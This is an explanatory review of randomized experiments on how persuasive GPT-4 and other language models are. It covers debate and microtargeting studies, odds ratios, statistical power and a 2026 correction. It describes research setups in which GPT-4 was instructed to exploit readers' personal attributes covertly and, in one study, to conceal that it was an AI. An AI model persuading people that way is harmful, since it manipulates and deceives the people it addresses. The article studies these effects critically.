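# Randomized experiments on persuasion by language models in Nature Human Behaviour and PNAS

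## What a persuasion experiment measures

Large language models are computer programs that learn to write text from very large collections of it. Researchers have recently tested how far these models can change people's opinions on political and social questions. In the usual experiment, which takes a few minutes online, a participant reads an argument written by a model or exchanges messages with the model, then answers questions about the issue. In 2024 and 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published a small number of these experiments, most of them using GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

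The researchers mostly wanted to know how far an argument from a model moves the average reader, and whether the model is more persuasive when it has some facts about the reader, such as age, religion or party. Giving the persuader such facts is called personalization. Political campaigners, who usually work from demographic and political data, call it microtargeting. The worry behind both questions is that a model can write a different argument for every voter in a country at very little cost.

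### Random assignment and the comparison group

If someone takes a softer view of immigration after discussing it with a chatbot, the chatbot may have changed their mind, but the news may have done so instead, or people who raise immigration with chatbots may already have been having second thoughts. To address this, experimenters randomly assign people either to receive the persuasive message or to join a control group that does not. Apart from chance differences, the two groups then start out alike, even in ways nobody thought to measure. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average opinions afterwards.

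Control groups vary between experiments. In Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, the control group answered the opinion questions without reading a message. Other researchers use a placebo, a message of the same form on an unrelated subject. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, used neither. Their participants debated in writing against GPT-4 or another person, and the debates between two people served as the baseline. The reported effect is therefore how much more persuasive GPT-4 was than a human debater. GPT-4 could be much more persuasive than a human and still barely change anyone's opinion, so this effect is not directly comparable with those in Hackenburg and Margetts.

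Experimenters also choose when to ask participants for their opinions. Salvi and colleagues asked how strongly participants agreed with a proposition, from 1 to 5, both before and after the debate, while Hackenburg and Margetts asked only afterwards. Asking beforehand is useful because the earlier answer predicts the later one. If the two correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first removes 64% of the variance in the second (0.8 squared), which gives the precision of a sample nearly three times as large. But people who have already answered once may stick to their answer out of consistency, or guess what the researchers are looking for. Asking only afterwards avoids these problems but requires more participants for the same precision. Both designs still need a comparison group, because someone who spends ten minutes arguing for a randomly chosen side may drift towards it or away from it regardless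 of what the opponent writes.

Once the data arrive, researchers can introduce more error by choosing which participants to exclude and which subgroups to look at. By convention, they call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. If they make twenty independent comparisons and there is no real difference in any of them, the probability that at least one will still be significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To guard against this, researchers can preregister a study by filing a public, dated plan of their hypotheses and analysis before they collect data. They may still depart from the plan, but readers can see where. Hackenburg and Margetts disclosed that they had added three background variables to their statistical models to make the estimates more precise. Salvi and colleagues had planned nine conditions and ran twelve.

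### Percentage points and odds

Suppose an experiment has three groups of 100 people. The first group reads nothing, the second reads a generic argument for a policy, and the third reads an argument tailored to each reader. Afterwards, everyone says whether they support the policy.

| Group | Supporters out of 100 | Difference from control | Odds of support | Odds ratio against control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
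| Control | 40 | – | 40/60 = 0.67 | – |
| Generic message | 50 | +10 percentage points | 50/50 = 1.00 | 1.50 (+50%) |
| Tailored message | 55 | +15 percentage points | 55/45 = 1.22 | 1.83 (+83%) |

The odds of support are the number of supporters divided by the number of non-supporters, and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. Here, "83% higher odds" and "15 percentage points" describe the same data. The first sounds larger, and a hasty reader may think the message persuaded 83% of the audience, when it added 15 supporters per hundred people.

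Readers also can't judge the practical size of an effect from an odds ratio without knowing the control group's level of support. If a share *p* of the control group supports the policy and the odds ratio is *R*, the share in the treated group is *Rp* / (1 − *p* + *Rp*). An odds ratio of 1.83 therefore means 55% support in the treated group if control support is 40%, but only 8.8% if control support is 5%.

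Odds are still useful for analysing ratings. Salvi and colleagues had answers on a five-step scale, where the step from "disagree" to "neutral" may not be as long as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". They therefore modelled the odds of an answer falling above each cut on the scale rather than at or below it, which requires only that the answers have an order. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, used the more common method of treating the steps as equal. They subtracted the control group's mean answer from the mean of those who had read a message, and reported the result in percentage points.

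Here a "percentage point" is one hundredth of the full opinion scale, rather than one person in a hundred as in the invented example. A scale from 1 to 5 is four units long, so a shift of 0.05 units is 1.25 percentage points. How many people would change sides as a result depends on how many started near the middle.

### What a non-significant difference leaves open

With only 100 people in each group, chance could explain much of the difference between groups in the table above. Researchers usually express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data. For the tailored message compared with the control group, the interval runs from 1 to 29 percentage points. It excludes zero, so the difference is statistically significant. For the generic message, the interval runs from −4 to 24 and includes zero, so that difference is not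 significant.

Finding a significant effect for the tailored message and a non-significant one for the generic message does not show that tailoring made the difference. That requires comparing the two messages directly. Here the gap between them is 5 points, with an interval from −9 to 19, so tailoring might have added a lot, added nothing, or done some harm. A non-significant difference also does not show that two treatments are equally effective. To argue that they are, researchers need an interval narrow enough to rule out any difference worth caring about.

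Statistical power is the chance that an experiment detects an effect of a given size if it exists. If tailoring adds 5 points, an experiment of this size has about an 11% chance of a significant result. Raising that chance to the customary 80% would take about 1,560 people per group. The required number grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. This is a particular problem for research on personalization, which compares two messages that may both work. The difference between them will usually be smaller than the difference between a message and no message.

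The published experiments differ considerably in statistical power. Argyle, Busby and colleagues, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), reported enough power to detect differences of 2 percentage points or more. Salvi and colleagues held 50 debates in each of their twelve conditions without calculating beforehand how many they needed. In their *Author Correction* (2026), they attributed a non-significant difference between personalized and ordinary GPT-4 to limited power. Even with a larger sample, a null result does not prove that there is no effect. When critics warned against treating a null result on tailored messages as conclusive, Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) and denied having concluded that personalization is ineffective.

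### The premise of microtargeting

Microtargeting became a public worry after the 2016 US presidential election, for which the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target advertisements. It rests on the premise that different people respond differently to the same message, but targeting helps only if the ranking of the messages also changes from one group to the next. For example, if one advertisement moves young people by 4 points and old people by 2, while another moves them by 3 and 1, the campaign should show everybody the first advertisement because it works better in both groups, even though the young are easier to move.

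Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, looked for differences in response across an unusually large set of experiments. In 29 weeks between March and November 2016, they showed campaign advertisements to fresh samples of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans, with a car insurance advertisement as the placebo. The 59 experiments used the same design and covered 49 advertisements and 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement shifted opinion of its target candidate in the intended direction by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, or 1.2% of the scale's range. It shifted vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

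A small average effect can hide large effects that cancel out, and Coppock and colleagues mainly wanted to check for this. They compared attack advertisements with promotional ones, candidates with outside groups as sponsors, the primaries with the general election, battleground states with the rest, and Democrats with Republicans and independents. The effects differed little across these comparisons. Democrats responded more to pro-Democratic advertisements than to pro-Republican ones, but Republicans showed no matching pattern. Only one of four formal tests rejected the hypothesis that the effects were uniform.

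They did not take the other three as proof that effects are uniform, for the reason given above. They estimated the spread of the true effects directly instead. From one experiment to the next, the standard deviation was 0.07 scale points for favorability and 2 percentage points for the vote. For a particular advertisement in a particular group of voters it was larger, 0.15 scale points, so a combination two standard deviations above the average would shift favorability by about a third of a point. Coppock and colleagues still call that small. It is about 9 percentage points of the scale, which a campaign might not call small if it knew in advance where to find it. (Anyone who quotes the paper should consult *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, which lists eight wrong numbers, none of which changes a conclusion.)

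The weekly results also show how researchers could mistake noise for evidence about targeting. If journals had published only the significant estimates of favorability, readers would have seen one advertisement that backfired by nearly half a point in May, one that worked by more than 0.4 points near the end of the campaign, and two more that backfired in October. Scholars might then have developed theories to explain what distinguished those four advertisements.

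These experiments measured only the effect of adding one more advertisement to a campaign already full of them, and they did not measure personality or moral values, which some advocates of targeting think matter most. Other researchers object to focusing on averages at all. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (PNAS, 2026) cites a large field experiment in which a social media campaign had no average effect but mobilized some subgroups differently from others.

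*Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues, PNAS, 2023) measured how much persuasion could be gained by exploiting differences between people. In the first of its two phases, described in MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, more than 23,000 people either read basic information about a policy or watched one of many video advertisements for it. The two policies were the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021 (an immigration bill) and a universal basic income. Campaigns also run tests like this. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 of them from 2018 and 2020, with over 500,000 respondents.

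In the second phase, Tappin and colleagues assigned over 5,000 new participants either to a control group or to see an advertisement chosen in one of three ways: at random, because it had done best overall, or by a machine learning model that used the first-phase results and between one and four of the person's characteristics. Targeting on a single characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best advertisement, but using more characteristics brought no further gain.

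The advantage depended heavily on the issue. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) notes that even randomly chosen advertisements moved opinion on basic income, but only targeted ones clearly shifted opinion on the immigration policy. MIT News reports that the gain was also smaller in a second experiment that imitated a less common campaign situation. These results conflict less with the advertising experiments of 2016 than they may seem to. The 70 per cent advantage is relative, so if the best single advertisement moves support by 3 points, a targeted one moves it by about 5. An algorithm that searches thousands of earlier responses for the best match may also find differences that a comparison of Democrats with Republicans misses.

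Using a language model changes how messages are targeted as well as the cost. Tappin and colleagues chose among finished advertisements using data on how similar people had responded to each. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, GPT-4 wrote a new message for each reader without such data. It was given only a list of attributes and an instruction to persuade, so it had to predict what would appeal to, say, an older Catholic Democrat. Other studies tailored messages to psychology instead of demographics. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) tested messages matched to psychological profiles, and *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) tested political advertisements matched to personality. The latter appeared in PNAS Nexus, a separate journal from PNAS.

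| Experiment | Journal and year | Model | Sample | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | PNAS, 2024 | GPT-4 | 8,587 | Single message, generic or tailored |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | PNAS, 2025 | 24 models of different sizes | 25,982 | Single message, generic |
| Argyle and colleagues | PNAS, 2025 | GPT-4 | 1,862 and 1,819 (two studies) | Single message, generic or tailored; six-turn conversation |
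| Salvi and colleagues | Nature Human Behaviour, 2025 | GPT-4 | 900 | Timed written debate with GPT-4 or a person |
| Simchon and colleagues | PNAS Nexus, 2024 | ChatGPT | Four studies | Political advertisements matched to personality |
| Matz and colleagues | Scientific Reports, 2024 | ChatGPT | 1,788 (seven sub-studies) | Messages matched to psychological profile |
| Velez and colleagues | Preprint, 2026 | DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,160 | Eight weeks of ordinary chatbot use, or one conversation |

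## Live debates between people and GPT-4

The best-known of these experiments is one of the smallest, with 900 participants. Between December 2023 and April 2024, Salvi and colleagues had people in the United States debate social and political questions in writing, against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the 600 debates, one debater received six facts about the other. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the results in May 2025. Journalists and AI risk reports have cited the main finding, that GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human debater when it had those facts. The researchers also concluded that having the facts made GPT-4 more persuasive, but in September 2026 they corrected the calculation behind this second conclusion.

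### From survey to closing argument

Participants came through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They first answered a short survey about their gender, age, ethnicity, education level, employment status and political affiliation. Some opponents would later see these six answers. Every five minutes, the experimenters' platform randomly assigned everyone who had finished the survey to conditions and matched them with opponents. It then drew a proposition for each pair, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms, and randomly chose which debater would argue for it and which against.

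In the first minute of the debate, before they knew which side they would argue, participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 and noted how much they had thought about it before. They then had four minutes to write an opening argument, three to answer their opponent's opening and three to conclude. This was a simplified version of the format used in competitive debating. Afterwards they rated the proposition again and guessed whether their opponent was a person or an AI, before learning which it was from the researchers. The researchers had told participants beforehand that their goal was to be as persuasive as possible, to keep them from spending the debate trying to work out whether they faced an AI.

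GPT-4 received short written instructions, which Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) printed in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, a working paper on the same experiment, which then had 820 participants. GPT-4 was to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and to address its opponent directly only if the opponent did so first. The length limit may have put it at a disadvantage compared with human debaters. In the personalized debates, the instructions also listed the participant's six attributes and marked political orientation as important. GPT-4 was to use this information "astutely" to persuade, without mentioning the attributes or revealing that it knew them. Human debaters in the personalized condition saw the same six facts about their opponent.

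The full design crossed two kinds of opponent (a person or GPT-4) with two levels of information (the six facts or none) and three groups of topics, sorted by how strong people's opinions on them tend to be. Each of the 12 resulting conditions had 50 debates, five on each of ten propositions. Half of the 600 debates were between two participants and half were between one participant and GPT-4, which accounts for the 900 people.

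Only 750 of the participants appear in the main analysis. When two people debated without personal information, Salvi and colleagues counted both, since each had faced an uninformed human opponent. When one had the other's survey answers, they counted only the person whose opponent had this information, as in the debates against personalized GPT-4. This leaves 300 people in the baseline group and 150 in each of the others. The researchers had preregistered the condition with informed human debaters only as a possible extra, so their plan had nine conditions. They also excluded and replaced 20 debates in which someone had evidently used a language model or plagiarized, and 13 with unusable or incomplete answers.

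### Scoring a change of mind

Salvi and colleagues reversed the ratings of people who had argued in favour of a proposition, replacing a rating *A* with 6 − *A*, so that every move towards the opponent counted as a rise. For example, a participant assigned to argue that students should wear uniforms might give a rating of 4 (agree) before the debate and 3 afterwards, moving one step towards the opponent. Reversing the ratings changes 4 to 2 and leaves 3 as it is, so the participant gains a point. The ratings of people who had argued against the proposition needed no change.

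A higher score can mean that a participant came to hold an existing opinion more strongly, rather than changing sides. The platform assigned sides without regard to participants' opinions, so someone who favoured uniforms might have to argue against them while the opponent argued for them. If that person ended up favouring uniforms even more strongly, the change counted as persuasion by the opponent.

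The statistical model, called a partial proportional odds model, estimates the odds that a participant's final score *Y* lies above each cut *a* of the scale (1, 2, 3 or 4):

log [P(*Y* > *a*) / P(*Y* ≤ *a*)] = *c*ₐ + *s*ₐ + *b*

The term *c*ₐ sets a general level for the cut, *s*ₐ depends on the participant's score before the debate, and *b* depends on the kind of opponent. Because *b* is the same at all four cuts, each kind of opponent multiplies the odds by a single factor, *e*ᵇ. This is the "proportional" part of the model, and it lets the researchers summarize each condition in one odds ratio. The model is only partially proportional because the starting score has a separate effect at each cut. Salvi and colleagues allowed this effect to vary because a test in the working paper showed that it differed between cuts. The same test did not reject a constant effect for any of the three kinds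 of opponent, although it came close for human debaters with personal information (P = 0.06).

Two people who debate each other do not give independent answers, because the same exchange can affect both. The researchers therefore treated each debate as a cluster when they calculated the margins of error.

### GPT-4 against human debaters

Against the baseline of two people who knew nothing about each other, Salvi and colleagues reported these differences in the odds of ending in greater agreement with one's opponent:

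| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | < 0.01 |
| GPT-4 without it | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
| Person with personal information | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |

The working paper, where the first effect was an almost identical +81.7%, includes the statistical model's coefficients. These imply that, averaged over starting opinions, roughly 25 in 100 participants would finish on their opponent's side of neutral after debating a person, and 38 in 100 after debating personalized GPT-4.

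Salvi and colleagues describe GPT-4 without personal information as on par with human debaters. With 150 debates, however, the experiment could not distinguish parity from a modest disadvantage or a large advantage. The interval reaches +77%, almost as high as the estimate for personalized GPT-4.

Salvi and colleagues also ran a simpler linear regression, which they consider less suitable for ratings of this kind. In this analysis, people who debated personalized GPT-4 moved 0.36 points further towards their opponent's position on the five-point scale than people who debated another person, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.60. If the scale is converted to run from 0 to 100, the difference is 9 points, give or take 6.

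Most of the 0.36-point difference comes from people moving away from their human opponents. In the working paper, the average shift after a debate between two people was −0.22 points, meaning participants moved further towards the side they had been told to defend. The averages for ordinary GPT-4 and for human debaters with personal information were also negative. Only personalized GPT-4 had a positive average, of 0.14 points. With a standard deviation of 1.18 and 150 participants, a rough 95% interval for that shift runs from −0.05 to 0.33, so people may not have moved towards personalized GPT-4 on average.

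GPT-4 may still have been persuasive. Participants wrote their own opening argument before they read their opponent's, and Salvi and colleagues suspect that writing it partly persuaded people of their assigned side. GPT-4 may have cancelled most of this self-persuasion, which would be a substantial effect. To measure it, the researchers would have needed another group who wrote the same arguments and got either no reply or a reply on an unrelated subject.

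### Where "64.4%" comes from

The article's abstract gives the main result in a second form. In debate pairs where GPT-4 and humans were not equally persuasive, personalized GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. The figure corresponds to the odds ratio divided by one plus itself:

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 1.812 / 2.812 = 0.644

To see why this works, suppose one participant debates personalized GPT-4 and another, with a similar starting opinion, debates a person. Their chances of finishing on their opponent's side of neutral are 37.6% and 25%, as in the example above. The chance that only GPT-4's participant finishes there is 0.376 × 0.75, or 28.2%, and the chance that only the other participant does is 0.25 × 0.624, or 15.6%. Excluding pairs in which both or neither do, it is GPT-4's participant in 28.2 of every 43.8 pairs, or 64.4%.

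The formula is exact for a yes-or-no outcome such as this. On the full five-step scale, the working paper's coefficients imply that personalized GPT-4 is ahead in about 47% of pairs, behind in 29% and level in 24%, so it is ahead in about 62% of the pairs that are not level. These percentages are approximate, but the difference between 62% and 64.4% is small compared with the statistical uncertainty. Applying the formula to the ends of the odds ratio's interval gives a range from 56% to 72%, where 50% would mean no advantage.

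The figure was soon misreported. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?* reproduces the press release from Springer Nature, the journal's publisher, which first reports that GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64% of the time and two paragraphs later calls it "64.4% more persuasive". Gizmodo's *AI Can Beat You in a Debate* repeated the second version. The 64.4% measures how often one result is higher than another, not how much higher. If GPT-4 were 64% more persuasive than the human debaters, it should have moved people 1.64 times as far. But the human debaters in this experiment moved people, on average, away from the side they were arguing for, so GPT-4's effect can't be described as a multiple of theirs.

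Other accounts word the result correctly but omit the condition that excludes ties. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a later article on medical information, reports that GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time. Francesco Salvi, the study's lead author, described the result similarly in an interview for Dolan (2025), *Scientists demonstrate that “AI’s superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality”*, and called it "a landslide". With ties included, GPT-4's share of wins is closer to half. These wins also come from statistical comparisons, because no participant debated both GPT-4 and a person on the same proposition.

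### The correction of September 2026

Each of the three odds ratios in the table compares one condition with ordinary human debate. Testing whether the six facts helped GPT-4 requires comparing the two GPT-4 conditions directly, because personalized GPT-4 could beat the human baseline through GPT-4's general ability alone.

In the original article, Salvi and colleagues said that the effect of personalized GPT-4 remained significant with ordinary GPT-4 as the reference group (P = 0.04). The working paper has the same P value. Based on this result, they wrote that microtargeting with GPT-4 strongly outperforms GPT-4 without personal information.

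On 3 September 2026, Salvi and colleagues published an Author Correction. They had miscalculated the P value for the comparison between personalized and non-personalized GPT-4, which was 0.0678 with the correct reference group. Personalized GPT-4 had 48.7% higher odds of greater agreement, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. They replaced the claim about non-personalized GPT-4 with a statement that this comparison alone cannot establish an additional advantage from personalization, and cautioned against attributing GPT-4's success exclusively to personalization. They also corrected some formulas that had used the post-debate score instead of the pre-debate score. The comparison with human debaters stayed at +81.2%.

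P = 0.07 is not much weaker evidence than P = 0.04. The estimated size of the difference did not change either. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219, both reported in the original article, gives a 49% improvement in the odds, which is still the best single guess from these data. The article no longer presents this improvement as established, and even the original P value was weak support for the word "strongly".

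Alternatively, the six personal facts may have made little or no difference, and the two GPT-4 conditions may have differed by chance. In that case, all 300 debates with GPT-4 could be treated as one condition. Averaging the two effects, with margins of error inferred from the published intervals, puts GPT-4's odds about 49% above those of human debaters, with P near 0.01. The results are therefore reasonably consistent with GPT-4 being somewhat better at this task than the people it faced and gaining nothing from personal information.

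### How large a difference the experiment could detect

Salvi and colleagues blamed low power for the non-significant result without publishing a power calculation, but their interval allows a rough one. (This estimate and the test of GPT-4 against human personalization below are the present author's own approximations from rounded figures, and do not come from Salvi and colleagues.)

The 95% interval for the log odds ratio comparing personalized with ordinary GPT-4 runs from −0.029 to 0.822. That width equals 3.92 standard errors, so one standard error is about 0.217. The true difference would have to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.61, to give an 80% chance of a significant result. This corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.84.

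The experiment could therefore reliably detect a benefit only if personalization raised GPT-4's odds by more than 80%, which is as large as personalized GPT-4's entire advantage over human debaters. If the true increase was 49%, as the researchers estimated, they had about a 45% chance of a significant result. For an 80% chance, they would have needed around 350 debates in each of the two conditions instead of 150. The experiment could have missed a real benefit, but its low power is not evidence that there was one.

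### Whether GPT-4 used the information better than people did

The corrected article still concludes that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did, based on how much the information changed each one's odds of winning greater agreement. GPT-4's odds rose to 1.487 times their level without the information, while human debaters' odds fell to 0.843 times theirs. The ratio of these factors is 1.76, so the information appears to have multiplied GPT-4's odds by a factor 76% larger than the one for humans.

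Neither change is statistically significant by itself, but the difference between them could be. On the logarithmic scale, the standard errors are about 0.217 for GPT-4 and 0.193 for people. No participant belongs to both comparisons, so the two are close to independent and their combined standard error is √(0.217² + 0.193²) = 0.290. The logarithm of 1.76 is 0.567, or 1.95 standard errors, which gives a P value of about 0.05. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.0, which means no difference, to about 3.1.

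A result this close to the threshold for statistical significance could fall on either side of it in an exact analysis, which anyone could run on the debates that Salvi and colleagues have made public. For now, the claim has about as much statistical support as the one they gave up. Nearly a third of the estimated difference comes from people apparently doing worse with the information than without it. This could be chance, or it could be because they had to read a profile and work it into an argument in limited time.

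GPT-4 with personal information clearly outperformed people with the same information. The ratio of their odds is about 2.15, with an interval of 1.4 to 3.3 by the same approximation. But this ratio includes any general advantage GPT-4 had as a debater, so it does not show whether GPT-4 or people made better use of the personal information.

### Weak and strong opinions

Salvi and colleagues expected that people would be harder to persuade on some topics than on others. They paid US residents to rate 60 propositions, then dropped the 10 on which raters agreed most and then the 20 that seemed hardest to debate. They sorted the remaining 30 into three groups of 10 by the ratings' average distance from neutral.

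Personalized GPT-4 had a strong effect on topics where people held weak or medium opinions. On topics where opinions were strong, Salvi and colleagues estimated that its odds of persuasion were 64.2% higher than a human debater's, with an interval from −14.7% to +216.1% (P = 0.14). Gizmodo took this to mean that GPT-4 had more trouble with entrenched positions, and Dolan connected it with earlier research on people with strong views.

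The results give little support to either reading. The 64% estimate is not far below the overall 81%, and the interval easily includes both. Each group of topics had only 50 debates per kind of opponent, so the experiment could reliably detect an effect within one group only if the odds ratio was at least about 2.5. The researchers would have had to compare the groups with one another to show that GPT-4 was less effective on strong opinions. They also report that personalized GPT-4 had a significant effect across all the topic groups in the nine-condition analysis they had originally planned.

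The groups are questionable. The working paper lists abortion and the death penalty among the topics with weak opinions, and school uniforms and the value of arts education among those with strong ones. Each proposition had about 20 raters, so a few unusual answers could move it from one group to another. Salvi and colleagues compared the groups with the opinions their participants actually held and found a very poor correlation.

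In the working paper's analysis of who changed their rating in either direction, people who started one step from neutral had 73% higher odds of changing than people who started neutral. Those who started at the ends of the scale were no more likely to change than those who started neutral. People also changed less on propositions that the raters had said they knew a lot about. Republicans had 60% higher odds than Democrats of moving towards their opponents (P = 0.02), but this was the only significant result among 25 comparisons of demographic groups, about as many as chance would produce. That comparison also includes every kind of opponent, so it does not suggest that GPT-4 was especially persuasive to Republicans.

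### What GPT-4 wrote, and who noticed

Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4's arguments with those of human debaters using software that counts words by category and scores writing style. GPT-4 wrote in a more analytical style and relied heavily on logic and facts. Human debaters wrote longer texts that were easier to read, said "I" and "you" more often, told more stories, and made more appeals to trust and to what they had in common with their opponent. GPT-4's instructions explain some of these differences, because they limited it to a sentence or two and discouraged it from addressing its opponent.

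Personal information made hardly any difference to these measures, for GPT-4 or for people. When the researchers wrote the original article, they believed that the information had made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive without changing its style. To explain this, they suggested that GPT-4 chose different points to argue. In the interview with Dolan, Salvi gave the example of universal basic income, which GPT-4 presented to Republicans as a source of economic growth and innovation, and to Democrats as a way to reduce inequality.

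Examples like this show that GPT-4 tailored its arguments as instructed, but not that a Republican found the argument about growth more convincing than they would have found the one about inequality. Testing that would require showing both arguments to randomly chosen Republicans. There may also be less to explain after the correction, since the unchanged style would be just as consistent with a small effect or none.

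In debates between people, only 52% of participants recognized that their opponent was human, no better than guessing. In debates with GPT-4, about three out of four recognized that their opponent was an AI, so GPT-4's advantage over human debaters did not depend on being mistaken for a person.

People who believed that they were facing an AI had 37.4% higher odds of ending in greater agreement with their opponent (P = 0.03). Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to concede to a machine because they aren't losing to another person, or that those who found an argument impressive may have decided that an AI wrote it. Personalized GPT-4 kept an advantage of 70.2% over human debaters when the researchers adjusted for these beliefs. This adjustment may not be reliable, because participants stated their belief after the debate, when the arguments could already have influenced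 it, and adjusting for something that the treatment may have changed can distort the estimate in either direction. For future work, the researchers propose a cleaner test in which a random half of the participants are told at the outset whom they are facing.

### Assigned sides, time pressure and paid participants

The human debaters may have been at a disadvantage because many had to defend a position they did not hold. Salvi and colleagues accepted this so that they could match strangers within minutes, and checked for it in two ways. First, they added the opponents' own opinions to the model and found no significant relation with the outcome (P = 0.22). Then they kept only the opponents who had already agreed with their assigned side. If insincerity had made people less persuasive, personalized GPT-4's advantage should have shrunk in this group, but the estimate rose to +122.8%. The interval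 ran from +6.2% to +367.3%, so the result is also consistent with a much smaller advantage over sincere opponents. The researchers want the experiment repeated with people who really disagree.

They have no statistical way to correct for the time limits, which they think may have made people less creative and less persuasive. The problem is most serious for human debaters who were given personal information but no extra time to use it. Salvi told Dolan that most people do not know how to tailor an argument on the fly, whereas GPT-4 seemed to do it almost effortlessly. That is a fair description of a ten-minute debate, but it does not necessarily apply to a canvasser who has an afternoon to think about a voter.

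The format also differs from most arguments online because the debaters were anonymous, took turns in a fixed order, and knew they were in an experiment. Salvi and colleagues compare the exchanges to discussions on Facebook and Reddit, but call their work a proof of concept and leave open how persuasive GPT-4 would be outside the experiment.

About 45% of the participants were under 35, and fewer than 5% were 65 or older. Each received about $3.15 for completing a debate, whether or not they persuaded anybody. Salvi and colleagues cite studies in which Prolific had better data quality than its competitors and produced results that often generalized, but they accept that its users differ from the US population. Because GPT-4's human rivals came from the same group, this affects the human side of the comparison as much as the audience. The researchers recommended bringing in competitive debaters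 and political campaigners. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) have since done so with newer AI systems in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, and the experts were also less persuasive than the AI.

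## Written messages tailored by GPT-4 to each reader

The debate experiment had only 150 people in each of its GPT-4 conditions, too few to settle whether personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts, of the Oxford Internet Institute, had already tested this on a sample nearly ten times as large, in a June 2024 PNAS article. In their experiment, which involved no debate, nearly all participants read a single argument of about 200 words, and GPT-4 wrote most of these arguments using some facts about the reader. The tailored arguments were persuasive on average, but slightly less so than those GPT-4 wrote for no particular reader.

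### From survey answers to a prompt

The participants were adults in the United States who spoke English as their first language and took part through Prolific. Each reported ten attributes: age, ethnicity, gender, education, religious affiliation, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. The researchers chose these attributes because earlier studies of microtargeting had used them and campaigns can find them in voter databases.

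For tailored messages, the researchers' web application picked one, three, five, seven or nine attributes at random and inserted them into a prompt. The prompt described a "Person X" with these attributes and asked for an argument to persuade Person X to agree with a particular position. GPT-4 also received standing instructions (a system message) to act as an expert in microtargeting and to suit its arguments, tone and style to the person, without mentioning the attributes, making the tailoring obvious or disclosing that it was an AI. The researchers wanted the largest possible effect, and they cite earlier findings that people think less of a message once they realize that an AI wrote it or that somebody has targeted them.

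The application also picked one of four issues at random: digital privacy, sanctions on China, support for NATO or renewable energy. After reading the message, participants answered a five-question scale measuring their support for the position it argued for.

### The four conditions

| Condition | What participants read | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No message | 10% | 860 |
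| Generic ("best message") | An argument written without facts about the reader | 16% | 1,370 |
| False targeting | An argument tailored to attributes the reader did not have | 10% | 860 |
| Accurate targeting | An argument tailored to the reader's own attributes | 64% | 5,500 |

The name "best message" is a little misleading, because it was GPT-4's only attempt at a generic argument. The best advertisement in Tappin and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, had outperformed others in a large test. The "best message" is therefore a fairly weak baseline for judging tailored messages.

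The false-targeting condition helps separate the effect of accurate facts about the reader from the effect of asking GPT-4 to write for one particular person. If accurately targeted messages had beaten generic ones, GPT-4 might have chosen better arguments because it knew the reader, or the instruction to write for one person might have led it to write more vividly. In the false-targeting condition, GPT-4 had the same instructions but the wrong facts, so a 61-year-old religious conservative might have received a message written for a 28-year-old liberal with no religion. If accurate targeting works because the facts fit the reader, it should beat false targeting.

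### Results on the four issues

The effects below are increases in support over the control group, in percentage points of the scale. The last column gives the P value for the comparison between accurate targeting and the generic message.

| Issue | Accurate targeting | Generic message | False targeting | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 | 0.171 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 | < 0.001 |
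| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 | 0.042 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 | 0.547 |
| Average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 | 0.226 |

On two of the issues, the accurately targeted messages had less effect than the generic ones, by about 40% on China and about 33% on NATO. The China result is hard to attribute to chance. The evidence for NATO is weaker, because a P value of 0.042 is not very surprising among four such comparisons.

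NATO is also the issue on which the accuracy of the readers' attributes mattered most. Falsely targeted messages had almost no effect, and accurately targeted ones beat them by 4.66 points (P < 0.001), so GPT-4 must have used the attributes in a way that made a difference to readers. However, untargeted messages were even more persuasive than accurately targeted ones.

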